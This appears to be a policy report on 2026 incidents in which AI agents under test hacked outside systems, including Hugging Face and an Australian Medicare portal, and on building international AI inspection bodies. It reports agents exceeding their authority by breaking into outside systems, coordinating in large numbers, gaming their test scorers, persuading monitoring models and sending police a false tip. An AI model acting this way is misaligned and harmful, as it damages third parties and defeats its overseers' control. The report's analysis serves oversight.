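In 2026, AI agents that companies were training or testing broke into outside organisations' systems or probed them for weaknesses. These incidents were a test for governments as well as developers, because oversight depends on public bodies learning of such events quickly and being able to get evidence about them. Fairly full timelines exist for two cases, both carried out by OpenAI's agents. They are the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face and a break-in at an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme.

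### How long governments took to find out

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July and blamed an autonomous AI agent. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to look more closely, and the next day it found evidence that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face had already called the FBI, which therefore knew about the attack before OpenAI knew its agents had caused it.

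The Australian case took much longer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a government health portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, during a review of billions of past training and test runs. It emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the public found out two weeks later, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the break-in.

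The table counts the days from the start of each break-in.

| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in began | 11 July | 19 June |
| Victim knew | By 16 July (5 days at most) | 11 September (84 days) |
| OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible | 20 July (9 days) | By 12 August (54 days at most) |
| A public body received notice | FBI, by about 20 July (about 9 days at most) | Services Australia, 10 September (83 days) |
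| Public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July (10 days) | 24 September (97 days) |

Another common figure for the Australian delay is 84 days, counted from the American date of the break-in (18 June) to the Australian date of the email.

Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the break-in on 19 September, 92 days after it happened. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI discovered it, at least 29 more before OpenAI emailed the Australian government, and another 9 before word reached the institute. A legal duty to report immediately could therefore have shortened the delay by about a month, and better handling within the government by at most 9 days. Only earlier detection could have removed most of the delay. Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems had missed the intrusion.

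In ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts". Services Australia confirmed the weakness within four days, including a weekend, once its staff had read the email. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, which was working through many other runs at the time, but a month is still a long time to wait before warning about a weakness that anyone else could have exploited.

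### Nine days inside the Australian government

OpenAI sent its warning to an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff check this inbox once a day, and they found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The weakness had stayed open to other intruders for 88 days after the agent used it.

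Services Australia had not involved the AI Safety Institute by 19 September, when an aide to the responsible minister asked by text message whether it had. The agency's security chief replied that his team had concentrated on checking and fixing the problem. The aide suggested informing the institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

Services Australia had technical skill, including a round-the-clock security centre and testers who could confirm the weakness. But the government had no established route for news of an AI incident to reach its AI specialists, and a larger budget for the institute would not have created one.

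In the officials' defence, the incident was minor. OpenAI said that its agent had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names but no patient records, and Services Australia rated the impact as low. Because the agency held its own logs, it was also able to search them and check independently that the agent had done no more than OpenAI reported.

Because OpenAI was based in another country, the Signals Directorate first approached the company's Australian team and then arranged a call with its security staff in San Francisco for 22 September. OpenAI had offered a briefing in its first email, so Australia did not need to force it to cooperate. The case doesn't show how Australia would have fared with a company that refused.

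The Australian government had its own reasons to control the timing of the news. Ministerial staff worried that OpenAI might announce the break-in first, and the agency's security chief planned to ask the company not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The detailed record became public only because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the papers. There is no comparable set of papers on how American officials handled the Hugging Face attack, so Australia may look slower partly because it disclosed more.

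### Incidents that outsiders found

Several discoveries came from people with no official role. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, a 27-year-old independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May, 59 days before the July attack. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, OpenAI disclosed part of this activity in August, but researchers thought the probing went further than the company's report described. They found no evidence that the May attempt breached the site itself.

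Outside researchers also linked OpenAI's agents to activity on a dormant German wiki and on RubyGems, a repository of software packages. In the RubyGems case, OpenAI's employees realised that their AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found the activity. A government agency could also look for such traces without the developer's permission, because they are on victims' systems. But no government made the first discovery in any of these cases or in the two with full timelines.

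OpenAI found other incidents in its own review. In late September, the company disclosed that its agents had accessed data from the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website. Former officials had warned in August that AI agents might accidentally intrude on government systems (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*). OpenAI's chief executive called the review "extensive and ongoing" (SecurityWeek, 2026, *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites*), so the number of known incidents could still rise.

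OpenAI also had an early warning. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that by 26 May, 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face, an internal team had noticed models reaching the open internet during tests. If OpenAI had been required to tell a public authority, officials could have used that time to ask questions or demand stricter isolation.

Officials who received a report would still have needed the expertise to recognise what it meant. OpenAI's own staff knew more than any official would have, and they did not prevent the attack. Sources told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that the company often runs several evaluations at once, which produce more data than employees can easily follow. Without expert staff in government, a reporting duty might have produced only another unread report.

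### Legal demands

American authorities could compel OpenAI to answer, but they used that power late. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reported on 2 October that California's attorney general had served the company with an investigative subpoena, in an inquiry his office had opened in September. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. That was 85 days after OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. The European Commission sent its first general requests to AI companies 34 days after the admission and asked about the incidents later.

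These dates overstate the delay somewhat, because investigators usually do some work before they issue a subpoena. The dates also don't show what caused the delay. The FTC might have lacked staff who understood the incidents, or its leaders might have hesitated to investigate an industry that the White House wanted to promote. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* points out that the FTC's chairman also belongs to a White House task force on AI that seems more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation.

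The legal basis of such inquiries also limits what they can achieve. The FTC has subpoenaed marketing materials and privacy policies as well as documents about the incidents. Engadget, citing Axios, reports that the agency is looking for violations of consumer protection law. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under such laws in October. A court can decide under these laws whether a company misled its customers, but a company that made no promises about its test environments might not have misled anyone when one failed.

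In November, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, confirmed a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over signs that agents had entered banks' networks. According to Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành* (2026), her office was collecting access logs directly from the banks. Investigators who start with the victims' records can test a company's account instead of relying on it as Services Australia did. This method works less well when the victim keeps poor logs or does not know that an intruder was an AI agent.

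One of Anthropic's October incidents was an unusual example of this second difficulty. According to Engadget, one of the company's models sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Police who receive a tip may not know whether a person or an AI model sent it, and only the developer may be able to tell them.

U.S. Representative Suhas Subramanyam said he believed the Hugging Face incident was unprecedented but could not be sure because companies report such events voluntarily. He has asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill that would create a framework for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models.

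### Did public pressure change what the companies did?

OpenAI announced its main corrective measures in its technical report on 26 August. They included stronger isolation of models under test, closer monitoring of its agents' actions and reasoning, and a central process for responding to incidents. California had not yet opened its investigation, and the FTC did not issue subpoenas until seven weeks later. The European Commission had sent its first requests only two days earlier, too late to have prompted a long technical report.

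The order of events makes it unlikely that these particular demands caused the changes, but OpenAI may have acted because it expected such demands. It knew that the EU would be able to fine it from 2 August, and it could foresee lawsuits and hearings. It also had commercial reasons to act, since its executives were preparing for a possible stock market listing and worried customers might leave. Embarrassment and sincere concern about safety could also have motivated the changes.

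In September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents in which its AI exceeds its authority. News reports at the time said the company would publish within six business days if a case was ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needed a minor investigation. These are useful targets, but OpenAI decides when a case is ready and how much investigation it needs, and it can change the targets without asking anyone.

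Some American AI executives went further and called for a slowdown in AI development. When a company says it has paused training or shelved a model for safety reasons, the announcement alone does not show whether a regulator influenced the decision. An announcement made before any contact with officials would suggest that the company acted on its own, although it might still have acted to avoid regulation.

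Governments had a clearer effect on their own systems. Australia took the vulnerable portal offline, asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected platform and set up a taskforce to review how agencies handle AI incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The taskforce will also consider whether OpenAI committed a crime and whether Australian law is adequate. Ministers plan AI safety legislation for 2027. Most of these steps prepare Australia to respond to another incident but do little to prevent one.

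### Private investigators instead of public ones

The most detailed public account of the Hugging Face attack came from two non-profit research groups. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research began work at OpenAI's offices on 29 July, eight days after the company admitted responsibility, and published their findings four weeks later. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. It also found that, contrary to common belief, the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored so that they could deceive the scoring system, and were less interested in stealing the answers.

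The best argument for private evaluators is that they arrived more than two months before the first known American subpoena and could interpret material that few officials would have understood. They had little time, at most 18 person-days on OpenAI's premises, and worked until ten at night.

However, OpenAI set the investigators' terms. They could examine only activity between 26 June and 13 July, and most of what they studied happened in the last week of that period. Their remit excluded the events in May, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation and its planned remedies. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, argued in *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* (The Indian Express) that the intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was.

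OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says the company cut nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Readers have to trust METR on this, which is easier because the report is open about its limits. OpenAI's technical report came out the same day. The investigators did not see it before publication and were not asked to confirm its claims, so neither report verified the other.

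OpenAI at first invited the investigators for two days, then asked them back twice to deal with gaps in the data. Ajeya Cotra of METR said the team did not learn important things about how the agents had organised themselves until its last day there. Without the return visits, the report would have been considerably weaker, and outsiders would not have known what was missing.

METR accepted no fee, but OpenAI gave it credits to run AI models, and it used about $400,000 worth. It needed the models because there were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for people to read in the time available. The models were not fully reliable. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called them "very credulous" because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed them. Public investigators would face the same problem and would have to pay for the computing. At that price, one such investigation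 would use 4 percent of the $10 million that the American testing centre receives each year.

A footnote in METR's report describes a less visible problem with depending on goodwill. The investigators knew that harsh treatment might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and this affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right of entry would not have had to consider how the report's wording might affect a company's future cooperation.

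In July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI to release its complete records so that independent researchers could study them (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). OpenAI instead let three researchers read selected records in its offices. Some restrictions were reasonable, since full transcripts could help attackers or reveal trade secrets. But Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, points out that nuclear and aviation companies also have intellectual property to protect and still give inspectors access.

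Air accident investigation offers a possible model. A reader commenting on METR's report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the online forum LessWrong argues that once an incident is serious enough, developers should have to accept investigators with the same access as the National Transportation Safety Board. The board, an American public agency, can subpoena evidence and decides what to investigate. It lets manufacturers contribute their technical knowledge under its direction, so it does not need to employ an expert on every component.

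A similar arrangement for AI could use METR's skills without letting the developer set the terms. A public body would choose the evaluators, pay them, define the scope and order the company to open its records. This would take far fewer officials than a complete public laboratory, but the body would need enough experts to tell a careful investigation from a superficial one, and the authority to make the company act on the findings, which METR has never had. If private audits were compulsory but there were no such body, companies could not refuse an audit, but auditors would still depend on them, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace a strict one with a lenient one.

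### Estimating what nobody reported

Most of this evidence concerns OpenAI, and much of it comes from the company's own disclosures. OpenAI may appear most often because its agents caused more trouble or because it searched its old logs more thoroughly than its competitors did. Anthropic and Meta reported smaller incidents, but a company that doesn't look for incidents won't find any to report. The average known delay also understates the true average, because incidents that are still hidden have no end date and can't be included.

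Statisticians have a way of estimating how many cases are missing when two searches cover the same ground. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's internal review finds 12 incidents and outside researchers find 6, of which 3 are also on the developer's list. The developer has caught half of the incidents that the outsiders found. If it has caught half of all incidents, there were 24:

estimated total = 12 × 6 ÷ 3 = 24

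The two searches together have found 15 different incidents, so about 9 remain unknown.

The estimate is valid only if the searches are independent. Conspicuous incidents are likely to be on both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. Late acknowledgements cause a worse error. If the developer reads about the outsiders' other 3 discoveries and adds them to its own list, that list will have 15 incidents, including all 6 that the outsiders found. The same calculation (15 × 6 ÷ 6) then gives a total of 15, which would mean that no incidents are missing.

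OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after third parties made them public, so its current list can't be used in this way. A public authority could solve this problem if it had the legal powers to make developers record when and how they learned of each incident, and the analysts to run its own search of victims' logs.

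## How hard it is to build international capacity

OpenAI's agents reached computers in several countries in 2026, and each government dealt with the company separately. By September, about twenty governments wanted UN members to explore creating an international body that could set standards and check compliance. Governments have built such bodies before, for nuclear material, chemical weapons and banking. The quickest of these carried out its first checks a little over a year after leaders proposed it, while the nuclear and chemical inspectorates took about a decade. The biological weapons treaty is more than 50 years old and still has no inspectors.

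### Four older bodies

The table compares three security bodies with the Financial Stability Board, which Canada has taken as its model for AI. Staff and budget figures are rough and are from recent years.

| Body | From proposal to first checks | Staff | Yearly budget | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | About 8 years (1953 to the early 1960s) | 2,500 | Over €400 million, with roughly €150 million for inspections and related work | Suppliers of reactors could demand inspections, and both superpowers came to fear the spread of the bomb |
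| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | 13 years (1984 to 1997) | 500 | €80 million | The end of the Cold War and support from the chemical industry |
| Support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention | No checks so far | 4 | About $2 million, including the treaty's meetings | Governments could agree on a small office after talks on inspections had failed |
| Financial Stability Board | 16 months (November 2008 to March 2010) | A few dozen | Roughly 10 to 20 million Swiss francs | The financial crisis and an older forum to build on |

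President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA opened in 1957. The United States could offer reactors and uranium, and countries that wanted them accepted inspections in return. The Soviet Union resisted strong inspections until about 1963. Inspections of all the nuclear material in a country began only in the 1970s, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and even then inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared. Inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, which ran alongside its declared sites, only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency's members approved a new model agreement that gave inspectors wider access.

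The chemical weapons treaty took longer to negotiate but came with a complete inspection system. The United States presented a draft in 1984, governments signed the final text in January 1993, and the first inspectors went out in June 1997. A preparatory commission recruited and trained them in the four years after the signing. Chemical companies helped design the rules and opened plants for trial inspections. They also had reason to want their governments to join, because the treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it.

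The 1972 treaty on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. Governments spent six years negotiating a system of checks, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would miss violations and expose commercial and defence secrets. Member states later set up a support unit of three people, and added a fourth post in 2022. The unit collects yearly declarations from only about half of the members and can't check any of them.

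The Financial Stability Board started work quickly, partly because it does much less. In November 2008, leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, called for a broader version of an existing forum, and they launched the board the following April. By March 2010 its members had reviewed one another's rules on bankers' pay. The board has no inspectors and can't compel anyone. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators, which already had staff and legal powers at home.

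In the two cases that led to real inspections, reaching agreement took longer than hiring staff. Money was not the main obstacle either, since the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) costs about as much as Britain's AI Security Institute.

### What inspectors could count

Model weights are harder to track than nuclear material. Uranium and plutonium are scarce, radioactive and hard to make, and inspectors can weigh a container, seal it and check the seal a year later. A model's weights are a computer file. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Copying the file leaves the original unchanged, so a seal would not reveal the theft. In this respect models resemble germs, which a laboratory can regrow from a tiny sample, and governments have failed to agree on inspections in biology.

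AI chips are much more like nuclear material, because inspectors can count them and few companies can make them. But hospitals and online shops use the same chips, so finding 50,000 of them doesn't show what they are used for. Better training methods also reduce the number of chips needed to train a given model. If efficiency doubled every year (a hypothetical rate), a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need 1,250 in three years. An agreement that limited chips would have to keep tightening its limits, far faster than the OPCW has changed its lists of dangerous chemicals.

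Counting chips would also not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was using its computers to test its own models, which no proposed chip limit would forbid. To prevent such an accident, an inspector would need to examine how a company isolates its tests, which is closer to a safety inspection than to arms control. A body that both counted chips and inspected test isolation would need two kinds of expert and two kinds of access.

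### Checking an agreement on AI

An agreement between rival governments would start with each government declaring its AI chips, data centres and large training runs. Other verification methods would then test whether the declarations were true.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for hidden data centres. Hidden centres may be hard to find, and developers are learning to train one model across many sites. Chip production, by contrast, depends on a narrow supply chain.

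Chips could eventually report their own location. A server with a known position sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 600 kilometres in two milliseconds, so if the round trip takes no longer than that, the chip is at most about 300 kilometres away. The chip signs its answer with a secret digital key, and the method fails if someone extracts the key and uses another device to answer for the chip. Chips therefore need better protection against tampering before rival states could rely on this method.

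Inspectors need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. In what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data centre keeps a register of its work. Inspectors verify as much of the register as they can, then judge whether the unexplained remainder is large enough to hide a violation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a centre has 10,000 chips and a forbidden training run takes 2 million chip-hours. In a 30-day month the centre has 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can verify 90 percent of them, 720,000 remain unexplained, which is too few for the forbidden run. After three months the unexplained total is 2.16 million, which is enough. Three such centres could together complete the run in one month. If inspectors verified 97 percent, one centre would need more than nine months. Inspectors therefore have to add up the unexplained chip-hours across sites and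 over time, and a small improvement in verification can delay a hidden run by months.

The table shows how close the main methods were to being ready for use when Scher and Thiergart assessed them in November 2024. They assumed that a determined government would try to cheat.

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Whether declared chips stay where they are | Available at once, given physical access |
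| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Many kinds of claim, from training practices to chip production | Likely to work, with strong precedents |
| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | Whether the chips can join a large training run | Probably minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access |
| Measuring power use | What kind of work the chips are doing | Probably difficult against a determined cheat, easier with temporary access to code |
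| Secure processors attached to chips | What the chips are doing, without revealing secrets | One version could take less than two years to design and test |
| Repeating part of the declared work | Whether the register is true | Needs a data centre that all sides trust |
| Testing a model inside protected hardware | Whether inspectors are testing the real model | Simple versions soon, but perhaps not secure against states |
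| An AI system that both sides trust as inspector | Complex claims, without revealing secrets | Depends on favourable progress in AI |

The limit on data flow can hinder large training runs without blocking everyday use, because chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while a chip that answers users' questions sends out only text. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but an outside connection only fast enough for text. Such a group can serve customers but can't contribute efficiently to a large training run elsewhere.

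Whistleblowers need no new technology and can report things that no camera would show, such as a manager's instruction to hide a test result. They also give companies a reason to keep their promises when no inspector is present. But an engineer in an authoritarian state runs a much greater risk by talking to foreigners than one in an open society does, so an agreement that relied mainly on whistleblowers would monitor open societies more thoroughly than closed ones.

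Basic inspections need not be expensive. Suppose that an inspectorate sends four inspectors to each of 200 data centres for a week, four times a year. That takes 3,200 person-weeks, or 128 inspectors if each can spend 25 weeks a year on site. At €250,000 per inspector for pay, travel and support, the total is €32 million a year, less than half the OPCW's budget. Analysts, cameras, secure processors and research on the less mature methods would add to this. These assumptions are invented, but the cost would have to be about ten times higher to be large for the governments concerned.

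### The proposals of late 2026

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the most ambitious proposal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on 21 September. Its signatories ask companies for mandatory testing before release and access for independent evaluators. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution". This body would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

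News reports differ on how many countries signed. The Finnish president's list has 22 names, which Hindustan Times (2026) correctly describes as 22 leaders. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and one name represents the European Commission, so the list covers 20 countries plus the Commission. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* gives the same count. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* counts every name as a state. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, gives 21 countries plus the Commission. Another country may have joined overnight, since the text was open to new signatures, or the count may include Finland twice.

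More importantly, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the Call. Hindustan Times points out that it is not binding, creates no agency and names no thresholds. Its initiators have not decided where a new body would belong. According to DCNews, Stubb told Politico that he would prefer something like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because it involved the UN. Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's coming G20 presidency would take it up.

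Canada's government has a different kind of body in mind. In September, Prime Minister Mark Carney, a former chair of the Financial Stability Board, suggested a similar board for technology. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the new board would evaluate AI models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. By contrast, the Financial Stability Board monitors the financial system and makes recommendations but doesn't examine individual banks. A board that tested models would need laboratories and access to unreleased systems. When reporters asked on 3 December whether the board would definitely be created, Solomon said only "We're working with our allies" (Global News, 2026). The same day, he announced $2 million for cybersecurity research at Canada's own AI safety institute.

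France's president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered about 50 participants in Paris and online on 9 November. ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, lists leaders from Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, as well as the US Treasury secretary, UN and OECD representatives and executives of seven companies. The meeting ended with the signing of the Paris Call for AI safety. According to Libnanews (2026), the French presidency announced that the companies signing included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, confirmed his country's support. Neither account gives a full list of the governments that signed, so the Treasury secretary's presence doesn't show that the United States did.

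The Paris Call is more practical than the September text. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating models, built on the existing network of testing institutes. They also promise a public collection of results that are safe to publish. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers, and developers promise ways to shut their models down. But the French announcement included no timetable or penalties. Japan's prime minister also stressed that states might supervise models in different ways, which leaves each government free to decide how much to do.

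The UN's scientific panel is co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. It published its first thematic brief on 21 September, two years after governments agreed to create the panel, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). That is discouragingly slow for a body that has no mandate to inspect a company or test a model for release, and so doesn't threaten anyone's secrets.

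Senior American and Chinese officials met on 20 September and pledged further talks on AI safety, The Straits Times reported. After Presidents Trump and Xi met, Axios reported that the two governments would set up a contact channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Such a channel can prevent one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack. The Soviet-American hotline of 1963 had a similar purpose. The two governments agreed to it less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis because neither had to open anything to inspection.

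### The consent of Washington and Beijing

American opposition is the largest obstacle to any new body. Trump told the UN in September that the United States would reject "globalist" plans to control AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the speed of progress was no reason to restrict AI through new global governance structures, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, which relays the Wall Street Journal. The same report cites many analysts who expect little from a standards body without American and Chinese support. It also describes the countries pushing hardest as mainly consumers of AI.

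One signatory, the Netherlands, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that produce the most advanced chips. A Dutch government that made chip tracking a condition of export would have real influence, although it has often coordinated such decisions with Washington. American policy is less uniform than Trump's speech suggests. His administration objects mainly to permanent bodies that could bind it, but it talks to China about incidents and sent a cabinet member to Paris.

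The midterm elections probably won't change this before 2029. The new Democratic majorities in Congress could raise the American testing centre's budget and hold hearings. They could also pass a law requiring incidents to be reported, but Trump could veto it. Only the president can negotiate a treaty, and 67 of 100 senators must approve it. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s. In 1997, a Republican-majority Senate approved the chemical weapons treaty by 74 votes to 26 under a Democratic president. An AI treaty would need similar support from both parties and a president who wanted it.

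Agreement can also be temporary. The United States left the OECD's 2021 deal on a minimum corporate tax as soon as Trump returned to office, as a former G20 negotiator recalls in IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. A company or rival government that expects the next US president to withdraw from an agreement has little reason to spend money on complying with it.

China's position is almost the reverse. It publicly supports global governance of AI and has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), led by researchers from Beijing and Cambridge, recommends a system centred on the UN and criticises export controls and "technological blockades". Yet export controls would make verification easier by keeping most advanced chips in a few countries. Verification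 would require China to accept close tracking of the chips that others try to deny it, and China might ask for an end to the controls in return. When Carney met Xi on 17 November, they agreed to strengthen cooperation, but EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) notes that the Canadian account includes no mechanism or timetable. China's general support for the UN is therefore weak evidence that it would admit foreign inspectors.

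### Salaries, secrets and speed

An international body would have more trouble hiring than the EU's AI Office or the British institute, which built its team under a civil service pay ceiling. Member states expect such bodies to hire their nationals, but people who can test frontier models are concentrated in a few countries. The OPCW limits most staff to seven years, so it keeps losing experienced inspectors. A new body could borrow specialists from national institutes, as the Financial Stability Board borrows many of its staff from its members. Borrowed staff would start work sooner than new hires, though rival governments might suspect them of spying.

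The problem of secrecy is harder to solve with money. OPCW inspectors accept managed access, which lets a factory cover equipment unrelated to the treaty. This works because they are looking for particular chemicals, but an AI inspector may have to examine what a company most wants to protect. Protected hardware could help by running only test programs that both sides have approved and releasing only the results. Until rival states trust such hardware, inspectors will find it easier to count chips than to examine models.

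Delay does more harm in AI than it did in chemical weapons control. If performance doubles every eight months, as Britain's institute found in some areas, it doubles twice in the 16 months that the Financial Stability Board needed, and six times in the four years that the OPCW spent on recruitment and training. A new body would therefore do better to make the duty to admit evaluators permanent and let technical staff change the tests.

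Many governments are also unprepared at home. Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială avansată amenință stabilitatea financiară globală, avertizează șeful Băncii Angliei* reports that Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, warned G20 ministers that many jurisdictions have no protocols for developing and releasing frontier models. According to IPS Journal, the Basel Committee, which coordinates banking supervision, works because its members do roughly the same job in their own countries. By contrast, few countries have an AI ministry, and those ministries can't investigate or penalise companies. A meeting of AI officials might therefore bring together a regulator, a diplomat and an industry promoter who couldn't carry out what they had agreed.

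### Use existing law or build something new

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thinks the Finnish and Norwegian plan would waste time. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, told reporters that a global agreement takes years to negotiate while companies carry on as before, according to the Swiss financial site cash.ch. He argues that the EU and the US government could act now by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking. He expects companies would soon stop behaving recklessly if their executives faced prison or they faced fines in the billions.

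The former G20 negotiator replies in IPS Journal that governments can create institutions quickly in a crisis. They set up the International Energy Agency after the oil shock of the 1970s and the Financial Action Task Force on money laundering in 1989. The negotiator argues that governments should first decide what an AI body has to do, then give it the experts and budget to do it, without waiting for a perfect place in the UN system. The body would also need independent technical staff and a rule that stops a country from blocking criticism of itself. The OECD's anti-bribery group, for example, can approve a report on a member without that member's consent.

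Spielkamp is right about the timetable for inspections. The negotiator's examples were quick because they coordinated governments that already shared a goal, and none began by sending inspectors into a rival's secret facilities. But existing law also has gaps. The EU's rules may not cover a model during testing, and a Californian or European prosecutor can do little about a developer in China.

The two approaches compete for ministers' attention more than for money. Enforcement now would help a later international body. Officials who investigate the summer's incidents will learn which records are useful and which questions companies avoid. Governments would also learn from a court ruling what their laws don't cover. Negotiators without this experience would probably write a vague agreement.

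### What experts expect

No well-known survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to ask experts directly how likely governments are to build a working international inspectorate for AI. The available judgements come from small teams or from people who signed a public statement, so they cannot be generalised to experts as a whole.

Scher and Thiergart give the most specific assessment. They conclude that verifying many international agreements on AI is "likely feasible, even if it is needed very soon", given great political will and some cooperation from the countries concerned. They drew on published research and conversations with experts rather than a poll. Because their conclusion assumes political will, it can't be used to judge how likely governments are to have it.

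According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, staff at AI companies and Anthropic's chief executive signed a statement that tools to coordinate the pace of development across companies and countries do not yet exist. They want such tools so that developers can slow down if they have to. The signatories know the technology well but have no special knowledge of treaties, and The Decoder notes that they disagree among themselves.

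A useful survey would distinguish experts' doubts about inspection capacity from their doubts about government consent. Respondents could estimate the probability that an intergovernmental inspector will have entered a data centre in both the United States and China by the end of 2030. They could then estimate it again, assuming that both governments had signed an agreement in 2027. A much higher second estimate would mean that experts see politics as the main obstacle. If both estimates were low, the case for funding research and training would be stronger.

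### From hiring evaluators to binding inspections

The steps below are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest. The cost and time estimates are rough, based on the older bodies and on what AI institutes spend today.

| Step | Yearly cost | Time | Whose consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire evaluators in a national institute | €10 million to €100 million per country | 1 to 2 years | One government |
| Protect whistleblowers | Under €5 million per country | Months, or up to 2 years if a new law is necessary | One government |
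| Agree on one form for incident reports and a contact point in each country | A few million euros in total | 6 to 12 months | Participating governments, and developers unless the law compels them |
| Set up a small secretariat for standards and joint tests | €5 million to €20 million | 1 to 2 years | A group of willing governments |
| Let outside experts review each national authority | €5 million to €20 million | 2 to 3 years | Each government under review |
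| Register chips and track their location | Tens of millions of euros | 2 to 5 years | Chip makers, exporting states and many buyers |
| Inspect data centres under a voluntary agreement | €30 million to €100 million | 1 to 3 years after agreement | Host governments and companies |
| Inspect under a binding treaty, with penalties | €100 million or more | 5 to 15 years | The United States, China and other states with many chips |

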